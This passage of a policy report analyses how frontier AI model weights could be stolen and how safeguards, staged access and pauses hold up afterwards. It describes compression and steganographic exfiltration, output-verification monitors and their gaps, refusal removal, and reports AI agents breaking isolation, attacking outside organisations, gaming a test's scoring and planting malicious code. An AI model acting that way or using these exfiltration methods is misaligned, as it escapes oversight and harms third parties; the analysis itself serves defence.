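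For SL1, RAND advised relying on the security of modern cloud providers, because a small company that builds its own tools is more likely to introduce weaknesses than to remove them. But when a developer runs its model on rented machines, the security of the weights also depends on the host's staff and systems. A breach at one large host could also expose several developers' models at once.

Confidential computing addresses part of this problem by using hardware to keep data encrypted outside a sealed part of the processor, even while the processor works on it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't simply read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step, though it was not ready for full production use in mid-2024. It still requires trusting the chip's maker. RAND also warned that weights would be significantly harder to protect in countries whose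 intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets inside their borders.

### AI agents inside the developer

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Developers increasingly give agents research and engineering work, and an agent with an engineer's permissions can access whatever the engineer can. An outsider might take control of an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. RAND's list covers cases where such text causes a computer to run the attacker's code, but not cases where an agent exceeds its permissions without any outsider's involvement.

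A break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026 but was not a theft of weights. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored.

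In the incident, the barriers meant to keep the agents apart and inside the test failed, and OpenAI was slow to find out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A developer that is slow to notice its agents inside another company might also be slow to notice an agent sending out weights. The comparison is limited because the test gave the agents a reason to attack things and weight storage has its own barriers. METR's account doesn't establish whether the agents could have got through those.

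Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that both companies had disclosed such break-ins in July, and that 29 lawmakers had written to demand explanations. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Meta and Google have since described similar behaviour by their agents, according to a Reuters story by Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

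AI agents also make RAND's attacker classes harder to apply, because the classes depend partly on how many skilled people are behind an operation. Agents can work around the clock, and an attacker can add more of them without hiring anyone, although seven hundred agents are not equivalent to seven hundred specialists.

### Size as a defence

Model weights are far larger than most secrets. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observed, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some training methods. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. Someone who steals weights over a network has to send out the whole file, and the time this takes is

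time = size ÷ outbound rate

A model with one trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB). Transferring it at 100 megabytes a second takes about 2.8 hours. If the developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes (GB) a day, the transfer takes 100 days, which gives security staff a good chance of noticing it. But if the thief first compresses the file sixteenfold, to 62.5 GB, the transfer takes only about 6 days under the same cap.

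RAND recommended physical limits on the connections between weights and the outside world, but its experts debated them heatedly. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously harm that work.

How strictly a developer can cap outgoing data depends partly on where the weights are. A research cluster has little reason to send out large amounts of data, so a strict cap causes relatively little disruption there. A public service has to send answers to its customers. If 100 million people each received ten pages of text a day, the service would send out about 3 TB daily, three times the size of the model in the example, so a cap of 10 GB a day on the whole service would shut it down. The developer can still limit each server, but a thief who controls many servers can take a small part of the weights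 from each.

Size is also little help against someone who can walk into the data centre with a few hard drives.

### Compression

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a thief could compress a model's weights. Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, typically by a factor of two to four, but a model compressed this way has to work immediately. A thief can compress much harder and repair the damage later with a little more training on their own computers.

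The method groups neighbouring weights and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns, so the thief needs to send only the list and the position of each match in it. It then repeats this a few times on the remaining errors. After the transfer, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains them on ordinary text.

The main experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. After compression to 1.15 bits per weight and training on one billion tokens (about 0.01% of the original training data), the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 56.5%. When a leading conventional method compressed it to the same size, it scored 23.5%, about what guessing would achieve. A model with random weights given the same training also scored at chance, so the knowledge in the restored model must have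 come from the compressed file.

Measured against the usual 16 bits per weight, this is about fourteenfold compression, rather than the sixteenfold Brown and colleagues describe. The earlier one-byte model uses only 8 bits per weight, so the same result would shrink it about sevenfold, and the transfer under the cap would take 14 days instead of 6. The test score also understates the damage. The restored model was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, with an average error of 3.69 against 3.28 for the original.

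The results for larger models are weaker. Qwen2-7B, with seven billion weights, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test at about 1.5 bits per weight. It scored 65.5% at 3 bits, where the conventional method did just as well. It had much less repair training, only 50 million tokens, so a thief who trained it for longer might do better. For Llama-3-70B, Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible, but they measured only how closely the rebuilt weights matched the originals, not whether the rebuilt model worked. They also did not test any model near the frontier, or any dangerous ability. Scores on a general-knowledge test don't show whether a restored model could still carry out a long cyberattack.

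### What a hidden transfer would take

The same paper estimates how long a thief trying to avoid notice would need to copy the weights. The thief has already broken into the server that runs a public service, can read the weights unencrypted, and hides pieces of the file in the model's answers to fake customer accounts, a technique called steganography. Brown and colleagues assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, up to 200,000 fake accounts, and answers in which a tenth of the data could be hidden weights. The table applies their formula to the kinds of output they considered.

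| Average user's daily output | Time at full size | Time when compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output matters even more than compression. A thief could extract weights quickly through a service that sends video, but only very slowly through one that sends only text. Brown and colleagues therefore propose keeping the weights on servers that send out only text, and producing images, sound and video on separate machines. A thief who controlled only the first group of servers would then be limited to the text rate.

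The times depend heavily on the assumptions. The assumed 32-fold compression is about twice what worked well on the small model. The assumed number of accounts also favors the thief. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its model's answers. With that many accounts, the compressed file would take more than four years to send as text.

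A thief's chance of success also depends on how likely the developer is to notice. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1% chance of detection per day, which gives the thief in the text-only case an 83% chance of finishing the compressed transfer. At 1% per day, the thief would succeed only about 15% of the time. Brown and colleagues did not account for the possibility that a more active thief is easier to spot, or for the computing needed to compress the file on the developer's own servers, which might raise an alarm.

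Researchers have tried three ways to make weights harder to steal. Extra training to resist compression made the file only 3–10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces taken on different days would not fit together, also worked poorly because a thief could undo much of the rearrangement mathematically, though rebuilding the complete model proved much harder. The most promising method was a watermark, a hidden code that records when and where a copy was made. It survived a short round of further training, but the researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark can't stop a theft, but it could help a developer work out which server a stolen copy came from, if the developer gets to see the copy.

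### Checking answers for hidden data

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, looked for data hidden in a model's answers. A language model calculates how likely each possible next token is, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the weights and the seed can nearly reproduce the choice. A thief who hides data in an answer has to choose some tokens to encode that data, and these choices stand out when a second, trusted server checks them.

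The check can't demand an exact match, because computers round numbers slightly differently and even an honest server sometimes picks a different token. Rinberg and colleagues estimated how likely an honest run was to produce each token, and looked for answers with too many unlikely tokens. The check takes less compute than writing the answer, because a model can process finished text in one pass, usually three to ten times faster than it writes.

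The tests covered four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the outgoing data could still carry hidden information, which would slow a thief more than 200-fold. Stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. At the higher rate, a popular service would have to investigate a hundred times as many innocent answers.

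The method covers only one way of stealing the weights. It assumes that the thief controls the server that generates the answers but not the server that checks them. It can't catch someone who copies a backup or steals the weights from a research machine. It also doesn't protect against a model whose intended behaviour includes giving away its own weights. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, which has a prototype of its own.

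The 200-day figure also depends on the thief sending the file uncompressed. At the permitted leak of 5 GB a day, a file compressed sixteenfold would take about 12 days to send. A leak that slow would not trigger the check, so the developer would need to notice the break-in some other way within that time.

Rinberg and colleagues pointed out that if a leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it. How much a delay helps depends on the developer's lead. If rivals would match the model in six months anyway, a thief who needs a year gains little. A delay of 12 days takes almost nothing off the model's value, but it gives the developer more time to react.

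### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The weights of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model have leaked, but in each case the developer had given them to other people.

The well-documented cases of copying involve distillation, which does not take the weights themselves. The Next Web reported that the accounts in Anthropic's complaint had generated more than 16 million exchanges. In November 2026, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of the apparent progress of Chinese models to abilities extracted from American ones. RAND lists distillation among its AI-specific routes because the resulting model can imitate the original. The copy is usually weaker, however, and the developer can limit distillation by monitoring its customers.

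In letters dated 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for details of their defences and for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one theft, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Alper wrote that few cases of weight theft were known, and that the companies had not immediately responded to requests for comment. No company appears to have published its answers since.

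Khanna's request for attempts as well as successes is useful because we can learn little from the number of publicly known thefts. RAND noted that most campaigns by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence service that has the weights has strong reasons to do the same.

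Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a particular model, and that 90% of such thefts would stay secret. Hearing no news of a theft should lower that estimate only to about 18%. Hearing no news is much stronger evidence against a public leak, because thousands of people would download the file and talk about it. If 95% of public leaks became known, a 20% estimate that the model had leaked would fall to about 1%.

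Chinese companies ran thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from Anthropic's models, which is some indirect evidence that they had not stolen the weights. A company that already had the weights would have little reason to do this. The evidence covers only those companies and the models they were copying at the time. An intelligence service that had stolen the weights might not share them with any company, since wider use would make discovery more likely.

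## What a stolen copy does to usage safeguards and staged access

Most usage safeguards are part of the developer's service, so they don't apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. A few are built into the weights and remain in the copy, and some of these are much harder to remove than others.

### Safeguards that run on the developer's servers

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards on the use of Claude Opus 4 at its release in May 2025. They included classifiers, which are language models and at first blocked only material on biological weapons. To train the classifiers, Anthropic wrote down which uses it prohibited, which were borderline and which were clearly fine, and then generated example conversations of each kind.

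Slower programs review the conversations afterwards. They are more accurate than the classifiers because they use more time and computing power, but they can't block an answer that has already been sent. They help Anthropic find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions. The company also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and it aims to retrain its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks. Customers Anthropic has vetted can get exemptions from some of the classifiers.

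Anthropic based this design on its conclusion, after consulting biosecurity experts, that AI would help people make weapons mostly through long processes with many rounds of questions, rather than by supplying single facts. Someone who misuses the service therefore has to get past the classifiers repeatedly, perhaps for weeks, and each attempt gives the company a chance to notice. With a stolen copy, the same person can ask questions for as long as they like without anyone else reading them.

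The developer also loses information about misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of abuse from December 2025 to August 2026, which the company could observe because they involved its own models on its own service. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If someone misuses a stolen copy, the developer has no record to give the police or use to improve its safeguards.

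Two of Anthropic's models show how little of this protection is in the weights. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. They have identical weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second report about its own risks. Fable 5 just has more classifiers blocking more kinds of request. A thief who copied the weights from a server running the public model would also have the restricted model.

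| Safeguard | Where it works | Effect on the holder of a copy | Effect on the developer's other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Last until the holder trains them away | Unchanged |
| Input and output classifiers | Developer's service | None | Unchanged |
| Account checks | Developer's service | None | Unchanged |
| Monitoring and bans | Developer's service | None, and the developer can't see the use | Unchanged |
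| Jailbreak rewards and quick fixes | Developer's service | None | Somewhat weaker if the holder finds and shares new jailbreaks |
| Staged access | Developer's decision | None | Still limits who can use the service |
| Dangerous material left out of training | In the weights | Much of it remains, unless the holder supplies the material | Unchanged |

Someone with a stolen copy can try millions of jailbreak prompts on it without triggering any alarm, and some that work there may also work on the developer's service. These prompts would still have to get past the service's classifiers, which are separate models that the thief may not have taken.

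### Refusals

Removing trained refusals takes few resources and does little damage to the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model the company was about to publish. They trained it further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its scores held up on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

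Hobbyists remove the refusals from models that anyone can download. CBS News reported that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the name for models altered in this way. The figure counts versions, so a popular model can appear many times. Peter Garraghan, who founded the security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

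A thief may be able to skip even this step, because developers keep versions without refusals for their own tests. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's o3, and Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on a variant of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. These test versions need at least as much protection as the public ones.

Someone who holds a model's weights can also get around its safeguards without altering them. Mindgard spent about a week tampering with the instructions given to Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and got it to explain how to make bombs and chemical weapons. If Mindgard had worked through a developer's service, monitors would have had a week of suspicious conversations to notice. Moonshot learned of the work because Mindgard chose to tell it.

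### How much worse a thief can make a model

Removing refusals gives a thief the abilities that the model already has. Wallace and colleagues also tested how far further training could push those abilities. They assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods.

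For biology, they trained gpt-oss-120b on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser. Many of its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. But it beat o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

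Training the model on 264 practice hacking challenges improved it slightly at best on a harder set that the researchers had held back. Without hints, it failed every task in simulated computer networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, and a little extra training on hacking did not fix those. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so against a live system would attract attention.

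OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in biology or cyberattacks. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its researchers gave no extra training to the competing open-weight models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

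The result is reassuring about gpt-oss but tells us little about the theft of a frontier model. It shows that an attacker with a few million dollars could not raise a model from below a threshold to above it. A thief who takes a model already above the threshold only needs to remove its refusals, and this part of the experiment worked almost perfectly. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons, even though it judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel ones.

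A model without safeguards can also do damage that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the Claude models that broke into outside organisations' systems during tests were deliberately run without cyber safeguards. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave several models internet access and ran one hacking challenge 122 times. In ten runs a model acted against real targets, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, as rud.is reported. In one, the model tried to slip hidden malicious code into an open-source project. The institute investigated and published what happened, but a thief running the same model would have less reason to monitor it and no reason to report what it did.

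### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusals are easy to remove because fine-tuning for refusal mostly teaches a model when to withhold what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learned the dangerous material.

The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons, then flagged every document in the training text that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch,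 each on 550 billion tokens, some with the filters and some without.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless topics close to the dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and the researchers detected no loss of general knowledge.

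The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing biology documents for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) and 305 million tokens. Earlier protections, added after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps at most. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end, and they resisted better than the alternatives in every test but one. One alternative, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to undo it quickly, but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

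Besides retraining a stolen model, a thief can give it documents containing the information it lacks. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well because it could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the documents, and a thief can easily do both.

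O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not a lot. An attacker who can manage a hundred could run several thousand more at little extra cost. The researchers thought a lack of good data was more likely to hold attackers back, since WMDP's documents and questions had cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This difficulty might stop a small group, but it is unlikely to stop a state with its own weapons scientists.

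The experiment also does not show whether filtering works on large models. Its models were small and not competitive even with others of their size. The researchers did not test whether anyone could use them to do something dangerous. A frontier model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains.

OpenAI's results for gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company had roughly halved the amount of biology in several training datasets, yet the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject almost entirely, whereas a model that reads half of a large collection of biology papers can still learn most of what they have in common. Outsiders therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it "filters"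 training data unless the developer also discloses how much it removed and how the model then performed.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Filtering is probably also a poor fit for hacking, because much of the knowledge hacking requires is ordinary programming, which developers can't remove without ruining a product that customers buy largely to write code.

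In a footnote, the same paper suggests that a developer could use filtering to keep sensitive knowledge out of a closed model, store that knowledge in a separate database, and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Staged access would then partly survive a theft of the weights, because the thief would get the model without the database. The developer would also have to guard the database, which a thief could send out much faster than the weights because it is far smaller.

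### What a thief still needs

A thief first needs hardware to run the model. Developers do not publish the size of their leading models, so any estimate of running costs is rough. The chips must hold the whole file in fast memory, which is 1 TB for the trillion-weight model in the earlier transfer example. An Nvidia H200, the kind of chip on which O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models, has 141 GB. Eight of them hold about 1.1 TB and fit in one standard server. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, running the server continuously would cost about $210,000 a year. The model that Brown and colleagues assumed in their study of compression, with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, would need four such servers, at about $840,000 a year.

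These sums are much higher than the per-token price suggests. At RAND's 2024 figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, 10 million tokens a day would cost a team less than $50. That price assumes many customers share the chips, but a thief with ten users pays for the same server and leaves it idle most of the time.

The thief also needs engineers who can work out the model's architecture, if that information was not stolen too, and write or adapt software to run the model across several chips. Removing refusals adds little to the total cost, but raising the model's dangerous abilities adds a lot. The seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed covers only the computing.

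A lone amateur probably can't afford these costs, but a well-funded criminal group could, and for a state the amounts are trivial. RAND assumes such a criminal group can spend up to $1 million on a single theft, so running the stolen model for a year might cost about as much as stealing it.

A shortage of chips limits large automated cyberattacks more than it limits help with weapons. A small team with questions about biology needs only enough chips to hold the model, which is one to four servers in the estimates above. Running thousands of hacking agents at once would take a large number of chips, and a thief who rented them would have to explain the order to a cloud company or hide its purpose.

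### One state, a few buyers or everyone

The harm from a stolen copy depends on who has it. If an intelligence service steals a model and keeps it to itself, it can use the model for espionage, cyberattacks and military research without the developer's restrictions. Terrorists and ordinary criminals gain nothing, so the classifiers on the developer's own service remain as useful against them as before. In a 2026 post on open-weight models, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and its security ministry. He ranked the misuse of powerful models for cyberattacks and biological weapons as a secondary concern. On that view, a theft that leaves usage safeguards almost intact could still be the most dangerous kind.

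A thief who sells the model has a reason to keep it scarce, since nobody will pay for a file that everyone has. The buyers would be few and rich enough to run it, but they could include the groups that the developer's classifiers exist to stop. Each buyer can also resell the file, leak it or have it stolen, so a sale can lead to a public leak even if nobody planned one.

Once the weights are public, the cost of running the model no longer protects anyone. Companies that rent out computing power already offer open-weight models at low prices, and less scrupulous ones would do the same with a leaked model, so users would not need their own hardware. Hobbyists would produce compressed versions for cheaper machines and versions that do not refuse requests. The developer's classifiers would still stop people who did not know about the leak or did not bother to switch, but hardly anyone who was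 determined.

A public leak would also have some benefit. CBS News reported that when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus blocked its reverse engineering of the attack. The company used open-weight models instead. Defenders might find uses for a leaked frontier model, though attackers would have it at the same time.

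### A simple model of the harm that remains

A short calculation shows how usage safeguards and weight security interact. Suppose the safeguards block a share g of the harm that misusers would cause with an unguarded model, and that each misuser gets hold of a copy with probability t. A misuser without a copy still causes the share 1 − g that gets past the safeguards. A misuser with a copy causes all of it. The harm left, as a share of the unguarded amount, is

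harm left = 1 − g(1 − t)

If safeguards block 99% of the harm from misuse and a misuser has a 5% chance of getting a stolen copy, 5.95% of the harm remains. Of this, 5 percentage points come from misusers with a copy and only 0.95 from harm the safeguards fail to block.

| Share blocked (g) | Chance of a copy (t) | Harm left |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 5.95% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
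| 80% | 5% | 24% |
| 90% | 5% | 14.5% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 22% |

Once safeguards block 99%, making them ten times better achieves much less than halving the chance of a stolen copy, because even perfect safeguards would leave the 5% of harm done with stolen copies. If safeguards block only 80%, though, raising that to 90% removes about ten percentage points of harm, while halving the chance of a copy removes about two. A developer gains most by working on whichever is larger, the share of harm that gets past its safeguards or the chance that a misuser has a copy. Weight security therefore comes first only when safeguards already work well.

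The formula can also estimate the benefit of measures built into the weights. If leaving data out of training blocks a share r of the harm even when the misuser has a copy, the remaining harm falls by t × r. With r at one half, it falls from 5.95% to 3.45%, about the same as halving the chance of theft. *Deep Ignorance* gives no basis for choosing a value of r for a real model, and r would probably be lower for a state than for an amateur.

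The reasoning so far treats misusers as alike, but they differ in how much harm they could do, so t needs to be an average weighted by that harm. If one intelligence service accounts for a fifth of the possible harm from large cyberattacks and has the file, t is at least 20% for those attacks, even if no criminal has a copy. The same theft leaves t close to zero for weapons made by amateurs, so a developer would need a separate calculation for each danger.

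An average also doesn't distinguish scattered thefts from one big leak. A t of 5% can mean that one misuser in 20 has a copy, or that nobody has one now and there is a 5% chance that everybody soon will. The expected harm is 5.95% in both cases, but in the second the actual harm will be either 1% or 100%, so plans for the two should be quite different.

The formula ignores the costs the thief still faces, so it overstates the harm. It also measures harm relative to that of a completely unguarded model, including harm that people could cause with models they can already download. If downloadable models make half of that harm possible anyway, perfect protection of this model still leaves at least 50% of it, and a theft can add only the other half. According to rud.is, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, in which case a stolen Mythos 5 would add little, but this is an opinion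 and the site cites no tests.

Finally, the formula treats the two quantities as independent, although safeguards can affect the chance of theft. Rud.is lists several ways Anthropic has been closing legitimate routes to its models' abilities, including stricter customer checks and protection against distillation, and reports that Anthropic expects this to make stealing the weights relatively more attractive. Better safeguards could therefore raise t, which would cancel some of their benefit unless security also improved.

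### Staged access

Staged access has publicly failed twice because someone leaked the weights. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for it. About a week later a download link for the weights appeared on the forum 4chan. The NTIA cited 8 March press coverage of the leak. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer leaked a compressed version of one of the company's models in January 2024.

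Both developers had given others the weights, so their control depended on the honesty and care of every recipient, and on licence terms, which the NTIA described as hard to enforce. The two cases are good evidence against staging access by handing out weights, but weaker evidence against giving selected customers an account on the developer's service, where a careless customer can leak a password but not the weights.

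The restricted releases of 2026 are of this second kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, calls the model the company's most capable frontier model. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix flaws in critical software. Mythos 5 is also available only by invitation. In September, according to Axios, OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers and gave ordinary customers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

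Restricting access to a model that is good at hacking gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have a similar tool. If a state or another attacker steals the weights, the restriction loses much of its value against that thief, who can attack systems that defenders haven't repaired yet. Repairs already made still help, even against the thief. The restriction keeps most of its value against other attackers unless the thief shares the copy.

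Staged access can also fail when no one has stolen the weights. Anthropic disclosed two such failures in its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the least dangerous people the classifiers are meant to stop.

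A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations, so reviewers saw nothing. When Anthropic found out, it had a model search the stored transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and most of the others came from people whose job was to probe the model for weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have served harmful or harmless ends. Anthropic corrected its February assessment of this risk from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps existed.

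In the second failure, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. According to Anthropic, the contractors did not access the weights.

An unguarded account counts the same as a stolen copy in the harm formula. If 5% of misusers have a copy and another 1% have such an account, the remaining harm is 6.9%, up from 5.95% with the copies alone. But the developer can review how an account was used and shut it off, which it can't do with a copy. Anthropic could search the contractors' old transcripts because they had worked on its servers, and it cut off the stolen key within 90 minutes of learning about it.

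## What theft does to a pause or a delayed release

Staged access keeps a model from most people, while a pause keeps it from everyone outside the company and sometimes from the company's own staff. How much a theft undermines a pause depends mainly on whether the weights already exist when the pause begins.

### Three points at which a developer can stop

A developer that pauses before training a model it is worried about creates no new weights, so nobody can steal the abilities that the training would have produced. A thief can still take the developer's existing models and the code, data and methods prepared for the new one.

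Few real pauses are that simple, because training happens in stages. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run, which was for reinforcement learning and would have started from a pre-trained model. A thief could have stolen the starting weights, but not the skills the run would have added. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months, after more incidents with its agents. It resumed in October with stronger protections and the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian news report. A developer that stops partway through a run still has the weights it last saved, which may be close to the finished model.

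A developer can also finish a model and then keep its own staff from using it. This is the easiest kind of finished model to protect, because the developer can encrypt the unused weights and store them offline, much as RAND's SL5 requires for weights outside production. But developers usually pause to study a model or build protections for it, both of which require running it. During the August halt, OpenAI moved safety research on Astra to its new secure environments before other work, so at least one copy of the weights had to be available to researchers throughout.

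The third kind of pause delays only the public release. Staff go on using the model, often for research and programming. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed.

A model without customers is harder to steal in some ways. Brown and colleagues imagined a thief who hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to fake customer accounts, which can't happen if there are no accounts. The weights also sit on fewer machines than those of a public model. But attackers can still go through employees, suppliers and research computers, and they have more reason to try because they can't buy access to the model or distil it.

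The risk of theft grows with the length of the delay. If a finished model has a 2% chance of being stolen each month, the chance that it has been stolen is about 11% after six months and 22% after a year. The risk would continue after release, since the weights would then be on more servers. But a theft during the delay also gives at least the thief access to the model before its release, which the delay was meant to prevent.

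If the model is stolen, how much a delay still helps depends on what the developer was using the time for. Research into how the model behaves remains useful, and so do better classifiers for the developer's own service. As with staged access, giving outsiders time to repair their software helps less once a thief has the model.

OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, suggests how much repair work there is. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. The model had also helped to produce working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. By then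 Mozilla had begun to release fixes, and OpenAI had sent 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers with proposed patches. Anyone who stole the model that week could have searched the same code for flaws that were still unfixed. The figures are OpenAI's own, and a thief might not find the same flaws.

### How a pause spends a lead

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its best model through the rival's own work. A pause uses up that time because rivals keep working.

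Suppose a developer is nine months ahead and pauses for six to do safety work. Without a theft, it resumes with a three-month lead. If a thief copies the weights two months into the pause and a rival is running the model a month later, the developer spends the last three months of its pause level with the rival. It also loses the three months of lead it expected to have left afterwards, so it loses six months of lead in all.

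If the lead is L months and the rival starts running the stolen model r months into the pause, the theft removes L − r months of lead, or none if r is larger than L. The table shows this for a six-month pause in which the rival starts running the stolen model after three months.

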